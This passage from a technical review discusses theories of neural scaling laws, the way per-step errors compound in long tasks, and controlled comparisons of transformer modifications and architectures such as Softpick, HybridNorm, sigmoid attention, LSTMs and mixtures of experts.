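Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, attribute the power law to how often different skills are needed to predict text. They suppose that prediction takes many separate skills, and that a network learns the most frequently used ones first. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) derives the scaling law from these assumptions. It assumes that the k-th most common skill is needed with a frequency proportional to 1/k^(1+s). A model that has learned the first n skills still makes errors on the rarer ones, and adding up their frequencies gives a remaining loss proportional to 1/n^s. If every skill takes up the same number of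 parameters, n is proportional to model size, so the scaling exponent for model size is s.

The exponent for data should be smaller than s, the exponent for model size. If a model has to see a skill a fixed number of times to learn it, then it learns roughly D^(1/(1+s)) skills from D tokens, and the data exponent is s/(1+s). Hoffmann and colleagues' size exponent of 0.34 would then imply a data exponent of 0.25, not far from the 0.28 they published. But in the refit by Besiroglu and colleagues, the data exponent is 0.37, while this simple version of the theory would predict 0.26. Michaud and colleagues have some direct evidence for the theory, because they automatically sorted a language model's behavior into skills and tentatively found that the skills' frequencies fall off at about the predicted rate.

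In this theory, the training text determines the slope. A better architecture might fit each skill into fewer parameters, which would lower the whole line without making it steeper. To change the slope, it would probably have to help the model more with rare skills than with common ones, for example by letting it build rare skills from common ones.

*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) also starts from the text but doesn't assume any skills. Earlier tokens help predict the next one, but a model can learn to use a distant token only if it has seen enough text to tell a real correlation from chance. Chance fluctuations shrink with the square root of the amount of text, D. If the correlation between tokens n places apart weakens as n^(−c), the distance over which a model can use context grows as D^(1/(2c)). If the remaining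 uncertainty about the next token falls as n^(−u) with n tokens of context, the reducible loss falls as D^(−u/(2c)).

Both u and c can be estimated without fitting the curve of loss against data. For a collection of simple children's stories, the researchers measured u = 0.325 and c = 0.88, which gives an exponent of 0.185. For Wikipedia articles, the exponent was 0.141. They then trained small transformers on increasing amounts of each text, and the losses fell at about the predicted rates. This is a stricter test than most theories of scaling have passed. However, these transformers could use only a few tens of tokens of context, while current models can take in more than 100,000.

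Cagnetta and colleagues think that many deep architectures, possibly including state space models, share this exponent and differ only in the height of their lines. Shallow networks should do much worse. A better exponent may also be possible. On artificial data with a strict hierarchical structure, convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter at every position, learn from less data than transformers. Nobody knows whether any architecture has a similar advantage on real language.

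Liu and Gore, whose hypothesis of fixed exponents came up earlier, look for the cause in the network instead. They add up three sources of reducible loss:

- Limited width. A model represents more features of language than its vectors have entries, so the features overlap and interfere with each other. This is called superposition, and the resulting loss falls in inverse proportion to the width.
- Limited depth. Many layers make similar small corrections, so adding layers works like averaging more estimates. This loss falls in inverse proportion to the depth.
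- Limited training. Softmax, the function that turns a network's scores into probabilities, makes learning slow down as the predictions become more confident. This loss falls with the cube root of training time.

The number of parameters is roughly proportional to the width squared times the depth. If width and depth grow in proportion, each is proportional to the cube root of that number, which gives a size exponent of 1/3. The data exponent is also about 1/3 if training time is proportional to the amount of text. Both exponents are close to the refitted Chinchilla values.

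The evidence for the separate mechanisms is less direct. In the same research group's toy model in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), the inverse relationship with width appears only when features overlap strongly. When overlap is weak, the exponent depends on how common the features are, much as in the skills theory. Real language models have a width exponent of 0.91, near the predicted 1, but *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) cautions that this match doesn't identify what causes the loss to fall throughout the network. Barkeshli and colleagues' results favor Liu and Gore over the skills theory, because they got power laws even from random walks on graphs, artificial data with no explicit power law.

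Liu and Gore expect mixtures of experts to keep the same slope, but a design that avoided softmax or superposition might have a different one. Linear attention is an unclear case, because it usually removes softmax from the attention layers but keeps it at the output.

The text-based and network-based theories could both be right. Liu and Gore suggest that the statistics of the text set the exponent early in training, when predictions are still vague, and that softmax sets it later. Under all of these theories, a routine change of architecture is unlikely to produce a steeper line, though none of them rules one out.

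### Small errors and long tasks

The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that the scaling laws themselves show poor returns, and that it is therefore a paradox that they inspired so much investment. The arithmetic supports him. With Kaplan and colleagues' compute exponent of 0.05, halving the loss takes about a million times as much compute. Under the Chinchilla formula, no amount of compute would halve Chinchilla's loss, because the formula's minimum loss of 1.69 is more than half of it.

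But loss doesn't directly measure how useful a model is. A drop of 0.072, the first gain in the table, means the model assigns the right token about 7 percent more probability on average. That may not help someone who wants a short answer the model already gets right, but it may help a great deal on a task with hundreds of steps where one mistake ruins the result.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, put the second possibility in a formula. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, errors are independent, and the model never corrects one. It then completes H steps with probability p^H. The length it completes half the time is

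H = ln(0.5)/ln(p).

The last column of the table gives the length for a user who needs the model to succeed 99 percent of the time.

| Success per step | Errors per 1,000 steps | Steps completed half the time | Steps completed 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 7 | fewer than 1 |
| 99% | 10 | 69 | 1 |
| 99.5% | 5 | 138 | 2 |
| 99.9% | 1 | 693 | 10 |

Raising accuracy per step from 99 to 99.9 percent makes the feasible task ten times as long, though it adds only 0.9 percentage points to the score on a test of single steps. When errors are rare, H, the number of steps at which a model succeeds half the time, is about 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles H. A benchmark of short questions is therefore a poor way to tell whether gains in usefulness have stopped.

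Under this formula, scaling still takes a lot of compute. If the error rate per step fell in proportion to the reducible loss, a hundred times the compute would only double the length of the tasks, because in the Chinchilla table it halves the reducible loss. Measured task lengths have doubled about every seven months, according to a result from the research group METR cited by Sinha and colleagues, while training compute has grown far less than a hundredfold in each such period. Errors per step must therefore have fallen much faster than the reducible loss, presumably because of better data, later stages of training and longer reasoning as well as larger models. Compounding makes small gains in accuracy worth having, but it doesn't show that more pretraining is the best way to get them.

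### Whether errors are really independent

Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task so simple that planning and knowledge should not matter. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of common five-letter words. In every turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. It had to give the new total without writing out any reasoning. The models were Qwen3, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and Gemma 3, with 4 to 27 billion.

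All but the smallest model in each family were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3, fell below 50 percent accuracy within 15 turns. At a constant 99 percent accuracy per step, it would have taken 69 turns to fall that far. Larger models stayed accurate for considerably more turns than smaller ones, and the benefit of size showed no sign of diminishing. But each family had at most four sizes, too few to fit a scaling law, and the researchers didn't try.

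The accuracy of individual turns fell as the task went on, so the assumption of a constant error rate is false for these models. To find out why, the researchers rewrote the record of earlier turns. When they made all the earlier answers correct, models with over 200 billion parameters were still almost perfect at turn 100. The more wrong answers they inserted, the further accuracy at turn 100 fell. A model becomes more likely to make mistakes when the record contains its earlier ones, and greater size didn't prevent this.

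Training versions of Qwen3 to think before answering stopped earlier errors from lowering later accuracy, which at turn 100 was the same whether the history was full of errors or correct. The researchers then measured how many numbers a model could add in a single turn with at least 80 percent accuracy. Without written reasoning, even very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 managed no more than six. Among the leading reasoning models of 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If errors were independent, Gemini's result would correspond to 99.81 percent accuracy per step and GPT-5's to 99.99 percent. That difference would be hard to detect in a one-step test, yet GPT-5 handled tasks 18 times as long. Architecture may also matter, since Qwen3-Next, a hybrid model, did better than some larger models that used only standard attention.

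Sinha and colleagues say that success on their task, adding numbers, is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work. Real tasks can depart from the formula in both directions. A model that can run its code, see it fail and fix it can complete far longer tasks than its error rate suggests. But some steps are much harder than others. If a project has 99 easy steps and one that the model gets right half the time, making the easy steps more reliable will hardly help. The compounding argument is strongest for long routine work and weakest where success depends on one difficult idea.

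### Task scores without a clear trend

Ability is also harder to predict from loss than the formula suggests. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reexamined an earlier study that had tested language models on 46 tasks. Once they had suitably transformed the loss, performance followed a straight line on 18 tasks, or 39 percent. On the other 28, performance got worse with scale, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, varied too much to show a pattern or had no trend.

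Seemingly minor choices changed the result. On one reading comprehension test, models trained on one collection of text seemed to improve faster than models trained on another, but the order reversed when the researchers measured loss on code instead of web text. Results on a common-sense test followed no steady trend in one study but a clean one in another study that differed in details such as the number of answer choices. In a third case, a trend was missing only because the models' losses were too similar to reveal it.

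This is good evidence against forecasting a particular ability from a loss curve. It is much weaker evidence that returns are running out, because an irregular trend can still be an improvement. The step formula predicts some sudden jumps. A model that gets each step right 80 percent of the time completes a 20-step task about 1 percent of the time. At 95 percent per step it succeeds 36 percent of the time, and at 99 percent, 82 percent. If a test scored only the final answer, scores would stay near zero for a long time and then rise sharply, even though accuracy per step improved smoothly.

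Lourie and colleagues also allow that better methods may make task scores more predictable. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that models pretrained on the same data tend to have the same abilities when they have the same loss, even if their architectures, sizes and tokenizers differ. This is compatible with irregular trends, since abilities can improve unevenly as loss falls but follow the same pattern in both models. A team that compares two architectures on the same text can therefore use loss as a first guide to which will be more capable, even if it can't predict how much more useful that one will be.

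## Controlled tests of changes within the transformer

Researchers have published many small changes to the transformer, usually reporting that the changed model beats the standard one. They choose the code, data and settings themselves, so part of the gain may come from those choices. In a controlled test, one team retrains the standard model and all the changed ones under the same conditions. Two large tests of this kind, five years apart, found no clear benefit from most changes, which is a good reason to doubt any single published gain. But the newer test could easily miss gains that would be valuable in a large run, and some changes may have failed in it because of how the team implemented them.

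### More than 40 changes at 223 million parameters

Narang, Chung and colleagues at Google tested more than 40 changes to a 223-million-parameter transformer in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021). They kept the training settings fixed and pretrained each version on about 34 billion tokens. They then scored each version on language understanding, summarization and question answering, and trained it separately on translation.

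Most changes didn't help. Some that did were minor, such as switching the activation function in the feed-forward network to SwiGLU, which lowered the loss from 1.838 to 1.789. Others, such as mixtures of experts, added parameters or slowed the model down. Several of the helpful changes came from the same codebase that the team used for the test, which suggests that gains can depend on details of the software.

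The team checked two other explanations. To rule out coding errors, they wrote to the inventors of 12 techniques, and all six who replied confirmed that the code was correct. To see whether tuning would help, they tried 25 configurations of the Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly. The best lowered its loss from 2.40 to 2.265, still worse than the standard model's 2.182 at that point in training. They tested tuning on only this one design, but argued that a really useful change should work without special tuning.

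Progress can be steady even when the failure rate is high, because developers keep the changes that work. SwiGLU is now part of the standard transformer, so newer changes have to improve on a model that already includes the best older ones.

### Nineteen newer changes at 1.2 billion parameters

Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the experiment at Tencent with newer changes. They count 20 modifications, but one is the unchanged baseline. Each model had about 1.2 billion parameters and trained on 23 billion tokens with the same settings. The main measure was the average score on 12 tests of knowledge, reading and common sense.

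Two runs of the same design score differently when training starts from different random numbers, which are set by a seed. With three different seeds, the baseline scored 48.20, 48.15 and 48.53, a standard deviation of 0.21 points. This is the noise floor, and a difference of about that size between two designs could easily be luck. *Three-Phase Transformer* (2026) gives an example at 123 million parameters. With one seed, a new design beat its rival at 30 checkpoints during training. Those checkpoints all depended on the same seed, and further runs showed that this seed was an extreme case.

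Testing many changes also raises the chance of a false positive. If 19 useless changes each have a 5 percent chance of looking significant, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95^19, or 62 percent. Zhao and colleagues therefore used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5 percent threshold by the number of tests. To count as significant, a change then had to differ from the baseline by about three standard deviations, or 0.63 points, instead of two standard deviations.

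Before the correction, six of the 19 changes looked better than the baseline, six looked worse and seven were within the noise. After it, only two of the improvements remained, Softpick and HybridNorm, along with five of the six changes that had looked worse. The table shows nine of the changes. QK-Norm rescales queries and keys before the model compares them, so that the match scores can't grow too large. GeGLU is similar to SwiGLU.

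| Change | Points against baseline, 1.2B | Standard deviations from baseline | Points against baseline, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softpick | +0.93 | +4.5 | +0.95 |
| HybridNorm | +0.67 | +3.2 | training failed |
| QK-Norm | +0.53 | +2.5 | +1.39 |
| QK-Norm with GeGLU | +0.34 | +1.6 | +1.69 |
| Gated attention with QK-Norm | +0.26 | +1.2 | not tested |
| HyperConnections | −2.03 | −9.8 | training failed |
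| Attention Residuals | −6.11 | −29.5 | −6.67 |
| SSMax | −6.21 | −29.9 | training failed |
| Sigmoid attention | −16.12 | −77.7 | −18.03 |

Even the two surviving improvements are less certain than they seem. The correction treats the noise floor as exact, but it was estimated from only three runs. A t-test that allows for this gives HybridNorm's single run a p-value (the probability of a difference this large by chance alone) of about 0.11, before any correction. Softpick, with three runs, has a p-value of 0.005, but multiplying that by 19 for the correction gives 0.10. By this stricter standard, only the three largest failures are clear: sigmoid attention, SSMax and Attention Residuals (which Kimi K3 nevertheless uses).

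### A closer look at the two winners

Because softmax makes the attention weights add up to one, a head (one of a layer's parallel comparisons) must put its weight somewhere even when no earlier token is relevant. Much of it goes to the first token. In a baseline model from Alibaba's Qwen team, described in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the first token received 46.7 percent of all attention. The version of Softpick that Zhao and colleagues tested lets a head ignore tokens completely:

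new weight = max(0, softmax weight − 1/n)

Here n is the number of tokens the head compares, so 1/n is the average weight. With four tokens and weights of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, the new weights are 0.25, 0.05, 0 and 0.

*Softpick* (Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji, 2025) published a different formula, which divides max(0, e^x − 1) by the sum of |e^x − 1| over all tokens, where x is the raw match score. The published version matched softmax at 340 million parameters. At 1.8 billion, with the settings used for softmax, its loss was 0.12 higher and its accuracy on four benchmarks was 2.5 to 6 points lower. So the best result in the Tencent test came from a variant, and it doesn't show that the published improvement carried over.

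HybridNorm moves a normalization step in each layer from before the feed-forward network to after it. At 3 billion parameters, all three runs diverged, meaning the numbers in the network got out of control and training broke down. They failed between steps 2,800 and 3,500, soon after the learning rate peaked. Three failures in the same window are unlikely to be chance, and researchers already knew that normalizing after the network can make deep models unstable.

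But Zhao and colleagues left out part of the original method. In *HybridNorm*, Zhuo, Zeng and colleagues (2025) also normalize the queries, keys and values, partly for stability. Their best version trained successfully at 1.2 billion parameters on a trillion tokens and averaged 64.15 on benchmarks, compared with 62.99 for the standard design. They also trained a 29-layer model without trouble, one layer deeper than the model that failed at Tencent, though much smaller. The full method might therefore have worked at 3 billion parameters. Still, the failure shows that a change can work at one size and be unusable, with the same settings, at 2.5 times that size.

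### When a good loss hides bad scores

Sigmoid attention weights each token independently, so the weights need not add up to one. In the Tencent test, its loss was only 2.4 percent worse than the baseline's, but its score on the tasks was 16 points below the baseline's 48, close to the roughly 31 expected from random guessing. SSMax, which adjusts how sharply attention focuses based on the text's length, had a loss 3.0 percent worse and scored 6 points lower. Attention Residuals also scored 6 points lower, but its loss was 13 percent worse. A team that looked only at loss would have noticed the problem with Attention Residuals but might have missed the other two.

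Zhao and colleagues attribute the sigmoid failure to poor lookup. A model can predict many tokens without finding one particular earlier word, so its average loss can stay low. LAMBADA, the last-word test, often requires finding such a word, and the sigmoid model's accuracy on it fell from 42 percent to almost zero. This can't fully explain the 16-point fall in the average score, because the researchers put the drop on each of the other 11 tests at 3 to 8 points, and all the drops together would lower the average by at most 11 points.

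Text length may explain the rest. Both formulas contain n, which here is the length of the text. The team measured loss on stretches of 1,024 tokens, the same length as in training, but most benchmark questions are much shorter. This version of sigmoid attention divides its weights by n. If the software sets n to the length of the question, attention in a 100-token question produces outputs about ten times as large as it did at the same positions in training. This mismatch would affect the task scores but not the loss. SSMax uses the logarithm of n, which changes much less, from 6.9 to 4.6, and its scores also fell less. Rerunning the benchmarks with n fixed at 1,024 would test this conjecture and take little compute.

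Sigmoid attention can work well in another form. In *Theory, Analysis, and Best Practices for Sigmoid Self-Attention*, Ramapuram, Danieli and colleagues (2024) lowered every match score by the logarithm of n and added a normalization step. Their 7-billion-parameter model averaged 59.6 on benchmarks, compared with 59.0 for softmax, and the two scored about the same on LAMBADA. They also found that dividing by n falls short without the right starting offset. The Tencent version divided by n and used a starting offset of zero.

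The 2021 test contains a similar case. Transparent attention, which adds extra connections between layers, had a loss only 2 percent worse than the baseline's, but it scored 54 on the language understanding tests, compared with the baseline's 72. Across all the versions, the rank correlation between pretraining loss and that score was still 0.87, where 1 would mean that both measures put the versions in the same order. *Small-Scale Experiments* found that models with equal loss usually have similar abilities, but a change to attention can be an exception, so a team should run task tests on both short and long texts before it adopts a new form of attention.

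### The cost of using one recipe for everything

Using the same training recipe for every variant prevents researchers from tuning their favorite until it wins. But the usual recipe suits the standard transformer, and some changes are useful mainly because they allow a different recipe.

Gated attention multiplies the output of attention by learned values between zero and one, so the model can weaken parts of it. Qiu and colleagues compared 30 variants, mostly against a baseline whose settings they had tuned. In a mixture-of-experts model with 15 billion parameters, the best gate lowered the loss by about 0.045. Using the same number of extra parameters for more attention heads lowered it by only 0.012. Gating also helped across several model shapes and training lengths, although the result tables give only one run per setting.

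In the Tencent test, gated attention combined with QK-Norm was indistinguishable from the baseline and scored lower than QK-Norm alone. Zhao and colleagues trained on 23 billion tokens at a learning rate of 0.0003, while Qiu and colleagues used 400 billion to 3.5 trillion tokens and peak rates of 0.002 or more. Gating makes training more stable, and at a low learning rate there may be little instability to fix. In one of Qiu and colleagues' comparisons, the standard model diverged at a rate of 0.008. The gated model trained normally at that rate and scored 56.5 on MMLU, two points more than the standard model scored at a lower rate that didn't make it diverge.

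Using the same learning rate for both designs can also make a change look better than it is. Ndubuaku, Mosoyan and colleagues (2026), in *A Controlled Study of Attention-Only Transformers*, removed the feed-forward networks and used the saved parameters for more attention layers. When both designs used the same optimizer and a learning rate of 0.0003, the attention-only model's loss was 0.039 higher than the unmodified transformer's. The gap grew to 0.068 when each design used its best learning rate.

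Training length mattered even more. With separately tuned runs, the gap between the two designs was 0.046 after 5 billion tokens and 0.0055 after 105 billion. The final gap was small but above the noise floor of 0.0015, which the team measured by training two mathematically equivalent versions of one model. The models in this comparison had the same number of parameters, but the attention-only model needed about twice as much compute per token. At equal training compute, it was 0.26 worse. Judging by these results, a developer who pays mainly for compute should keep the feed-forward networks, although the models tested were very small, with at most 87 million parameters.

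For the same reasons, the Tencent test can't rule out changes that need their own settings, longer training or much larger models. Its texts were only 1,024 tokens long, so it was also a poor test of methods meant for long documents, such as SSMax. The researchers chose the 19 changes to cover several categories, so "most" refers to those 19, not to everything published since 2021.

### What small gains are worth

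A change can be worthwhile even if its measured gain doesn't exceed the noise. The 3-billion-parameter baseline scored 1.6 points more than the 1.2-billion one, using the same amount of text and about 2.5 times the compute. At that rate, the 0.63 points needed to pass the corrected threshold correspond to a compute-equivalent gain of about 1.4. This is a rough estimate from only two model sizes, but it suggests that the test would usually miss a gain of 1.2, which is well worth having on a very large run.

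The results at 3 billion parameters are also more favorable than the study's title suggests. Zhao and colleagues retrained models with promising changes, and all seven that completed the run beat the baseline, by 0.9 to 1.7 points. The largest gain matched the baseline's own gain from growing 2.5-fold. But all seven comparisons use a single baseline run. If that run scored low by chance, all seven gains are too large, so a few more baseline runs would be the most useful addition to the study.

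The order of the seven changed a lot between the two sizes. Softpick fell from first place to sixth, and the top three all used QK-Norm, alone or in combination. Elsewhere, Ndubuaku and colleagues found that QK-Norm was what kept their 48-layer attention-only models trainable, and the developers of Apertus, an open Swiss model, adopted it after their own tests. QK-Norm is a better bet than Softpick, even though Softpick did better in the corrected statistics.

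Combining small improvements usually yields less than their separate gains would suggest. In OpenAI's Parameter Golf contest of 2026, participants had ten minutes on eight chips to train a model that fit, with its code, into 16 megabytes. In six weeks, the best verified score, a measure of prediction error, improved by 13.6 percent. Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026), in *Parameter Golf*, found that single techniques rarely contributed more than 1 percent, and that most techniques' apparent benefits shrank among entries that were already strong. The clearest exception was an old technique, blending in statistics about short sequences of text. This evidence is observational, and good teams adopt many techniques at once. Some of the progress also came from better ways of scoring the same model. In the controlled experiments of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), several improvements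 together gave a compute-equivalent gain of 7.9 over an older recurrent network, compared with the 21.7 predicted by multiplying their separate gains.

Developers therefore need to test changes together as well as separately. *Apertus* (2025) tested each change on a well-tuned model with 1.5 billion parameters, then combined the successful ones in a 3-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens. The combined design trained more stably than a tuned standard model. A run like this can reveal both gains that overlap and failures that appear only at the larger size.

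## Controlled comparisons of different architectures across model sizes

Most tests of changes to the transformer covered only one or two model sizes. Researchers have to train each design at several sizes and compare the fitted lines to tell whether a design's scaling line is steeper or only lower. The switch from recurrent networks to the transformer probably changed the slope, while most later refinements have hardly changed it. Study results conflict on whether hybrids and mixtures of experts change it.

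### Ten designs in 2022

For *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues at Google trained over 100 models, covering ten architectures and sizes from 15 million to 40 billion parameters. Every model trained for the same number of steps on the same web text. The table gives the final loss for four of the designs. The Evolved Transformer came from an automated search and mixes attention with convolutions. The lightweight convolution model replaces attention with small filters over neighboring tokens, and Performer is an early form of linear attention. The ordinary transformer had 16 million parameters at the smallest size and 2.9 billion at the largest.

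| Size | Transformer | Evolved Transformer | Lightweight convolution | Performer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 2.47 | 2.45 | 2.50 | 2.88 |
| Small | 2.02 | 2.04 | 2.10 | 2.44 |
| Base | 1.75 | 1.79 | 1.95 | 2.23 |
| Large | 1.61 | 1.62 | 1.76 | 2.16 |
| XL | 1.49 | 1.55 | 1.75 | – |

A team that tested only the smallest size would have chosen the Evolved Transformer. At the largest size, it was 0.06 behind, and the convolutional model, which had been almost level at the smallest size, was 0.26 behind. Performer was behind at every size, and its score on a question-answering test fell from 38 at the Base size to 31 at Large.

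The ordinary transformer had the steepest slope of the ten designs, but a version with a more elaborate output step, called a mixture of softmaxes, had a lower loss at all five sizes. Its lead shrank from 0.10 to 0.04 as the models grew, and at the largest size it needed about three-quarters more operations than the ordinary transformer. A shallower slope isn't always a fault, because a design that starts with a lower loss has less room to improve.

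These slopes are rough because the main results cover at most five sizes per design, and the team used one training recipe for all of them. Performer is also a poor guide to current linear attention, which has better ways of updating its running summary and usually works alongside some full-attention layers.

### The transformer against the LSTM

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues at MIT, measures slopes more carefully but on much smaller models. The team wanted to explain an earlier estimate, by Ho and colleagues, that better methods made language model training about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They trained a modern transformer, a 2017-style transformer without four later refinements, and an LSTM, the recurrent design that was standard before the transformer. The transformers had 1.6 to 29 million parameters and the LSTMs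 1.6 to 20.5 million. The team tuned the learning rate separately for each design and fitted these curves, where C is training compute in FLOP:

- Modern transformer: L = 1.9 + 86.2 · C^(−0.093)
- 2017-style transformer: L = 1.9 + 74.9 · C^(−0.089)
- LSTM: L = 1.9 + 39.7 · C^(−0.067)

The compute-equivalent gain is the ratio of the compute two designs need to reach the same loss, calculated by solving each design's equation for compute. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5.

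The gain therefore grows with compute. If C is the LSTM's compute, the two curves imply a gain proportional to C^(1 − 0.067/0.093), or about C^0.28. The LSTM needs about a hundred times as much compute to reach the harder target as the easier one, and 100^0.28 is 3.6, which accounts for the rise from 7.9 to 29. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a gain of about 77 at 2017 compute levels.

The same calculation for the two transformers gives an exponent of only about 0.04, so ten times the compute raises the gain from the later refinements by about 10%. The team treated this gain as constant. They also found almost no difference in slope between two optimizers, which are the methods that adjust the parameters during training.

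The refinements also added little in total. The earlier comparison of 7.9 with a predicted 21.7 included the switch from the LSTM. The separate gains from the four transformer refinements alone multiply to 3.55, but the four together gave a gain of only 1.33. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the parts of each design suit one another, so putting one old part into a modern model can do more harm than that part did in the old model. Tests that remove one part at a time therefore exaggerate what each contributed.

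A gain that grows with compute can also make progress look faster than it is. Suppose developers train mixture-of-experts transformers with more compute each year and change nothing else. By the team's estimates, the models' advantage over an LSTM would grow by about 63 percent a year, while their advantage over an ordinary transformer would stay at a factor of two. The comparison with the LSTM would make it seem that developers were inventing better methods every year, when they were only using more compute.

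### How two changes account for 88 percent

Gundlach and colleagues then extended their curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the compute they give for a notable model in 2023. Because gains multiply, they compared the logarithms of the gains. On that scale, a 352-fold gain is 72 percent of a 3,360-fold gain.

| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of the total in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to a transformer scaled by Kaplan and colleagues' advice | 352 | 72% |
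| From that advice to Chinchilla's balance of parameters and data | 3.7 | 16% |
| All changes assumed to give a constant gain | 2.6 | 12% |
| Together | about 3,360 | 100% |

The two changes that depend on scale make up the 88 percent, but only the first is a change of architecture. The figure for the second comes from the original Chinchilla formula and assumes that developers followed the earlier advice. The 2.6 includes a factor of 2 for mixtures of experts, which the team took from other papers. Ho and colleagues' figure of 22,000 is 6.5 times the total, and better data or untested inventions may explain the difference.

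The main weakness is the extrapolation. The largest runs used roughly 10^17 FLOP, by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, which is about a hundred-thousandth of the 2023 figure. If the gap between the LSTM's exponent and the transformer's were 25 percent smaller or larger, with the loss at 10^16 FLOP unchanged, the total gain would range from 485 to 35,860. The abstract for the ICML 2026 version of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives 6,930, twice the current figure. Even the 29 seems to involve some extrapolation, because the LSTM's fitted curve reaches that target at nearly 10^18 FLOP.

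The LSTMs were also very small once the table of token vectors is excluded. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and 384 numbers per token, this table takes up 19.3 million of the largest LSTM's 20.5 million parameters. That leaves about 1.2 million for the recurrent network, compared with about 16 million outside the table in the largest transformer. Every LSTM had a single layer, because two layers did worse at these sizes, but a large LSTM might need more layers and follow a different curve. Tuning also mattered. Removing dropout, an old technique against overfitting, lowered one small LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. However, the test used passages of only 128 tokens, which probably helped the LSTMs, since Kaplan and colleagues had found that LSTMs fall behind on later tokens.

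The study can support either side of the argument about keeping the transformer. If four well-known refinements together save only a quarter of the compute, a developer loses little by leaving the details alone. But the switch to the transformer was worth far more than all the later refinements in the table, so a developer who had stayed with the previous design would have missed the largest gain. This contrast is more reliable than the figure of 352, because the two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the total gain, measured in logarithms, in all of the team's sensitivity tests. It does not show how likely developers are to find another change as large.

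The transformer's advantage was also easy to see at small scale. It led by a factor of 7.9 in tiny models, and the fitted curves cross at around 10^13 FLOP, far below any useful training run. Unlike in the earlier example of crossing curves, a developer would not have had to persist with a design that lost every small test.

### Replies to the study

Anson Ho, who had led the work behind the 22,000 estimate, gave a partly favorable reply in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* in February 2026. His best guess was that AI software overall had improved tenfold a year, but he found it hard to believe that architecture and training methods had improved that fast. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, released almost six years earlier, though their designs are quite similar. Scale-dependent gains would help to resolve this discrepancy.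 But Ho called the extrapolation heroic and thought the study had neglected gains from better data. He also pointed out that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which scale-dependent gains can't easily explain.

*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) combined published training recipes from 2019 to 2025 with published text collections from the same years, at up to 10^19 FLOP. On a set of fairly easy benchmarks, newer recipes, including changes to architecture and optimizers, gave a compute-equivalent gain of 3.7, while newer text gave 12.0. The 3.7 is larger than the 1.33 for the four refinements, perhaps because the recipes contain more changes or because the test used more compute and a different measure of success. Patel and Han warn that their runs may also have been too small to reveal scale-dependent gains. They think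 many architectural changes were valuable mainly because they made larger runs possible, which a comparison at equal compute doesn't capture.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 post, estimates that progress in the core training method since 2018 consists of the transformer and perhaps another tenfold improvement. As a check, it uses nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 but costs about $73 to train instead of $43,000. The post splits this 600-fold saving into factors of 6 for cheaper hardware, 5 for better training methods, 2.5 for more efficient software and 8 for better data. These are guesses by a self-described outsider. A commenter objected that Gundlach and colleagues had tested only a few of many inventions, and estimated that the Muon optimizer, which they left out, roughly halves the compute needed. One of the study's authors replied that Muon and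 several other inventions on the commenter's list came after the period they were trying to explain.

### Mixtures of experts

The objection that would most change the study's account is about mixtures of experts. Gundlach and colleagues assumed that these give a constant twofold gain. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites one paper that estimates a sevenfold gain at 10^22 FLOP and another that estimates a twentyfold gain at 10^20 FLOP. At most one of these estimates can be right for a typical design, because the larger one is for less compute, but both papers found that the gain grows with compute.

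The 2022 comparison shows a hint of the same trend. At the smallest size, its mixture-of-experts model, the Switch Transformer, had a loss of 2.01, about the same as the 2.02 of an ordinary transformer that used slightly more operations. The second-largest Switch model reached 1.56, better than the 1.61 of an ordinary transformer that used about 50 percent more operations. The largest Switch model had a higher loss, 1.62, but Tay and colleagues say they scaled it badly and advise readers not to judge the design by it.

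If the gain at 2023 compute was 7 instead of 2, the total in the table would rise from 3,360 to about 11,800. Mixtures of experts would then be the second most valuable change, behind the transformer and ahead of the Chinchilla correction. That would weaken the case for leaving the transformer's details alone, since the experts replace a standard part of every layer. It would also mean that small tests had understated the benefit of a design that developers now use widely. Forethought expects such changes to become easier to find as budgets grow, because a large advantage shows even in a clumsy implementation. The operation count leaves out the extra memory and communication that experts need, so the saving in money is smaller than any of these figures suggest.

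### Hybrids and linear attention

In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) compared two models with about 7 billion parameters, trained on up to 6 trillion tokens, a scale that outside researchers can rarely afford. Olmo 3 uses full attention in a quarter of its layers. The rest use sliding-window attention, a sparse form that reads only the most recent 4,096 tokens. Olmo Hybrid replaces the sliding-window layers with Gated DeltaNet, a kind of linear attention that can erase an old entry in its running summary before writing a new one.

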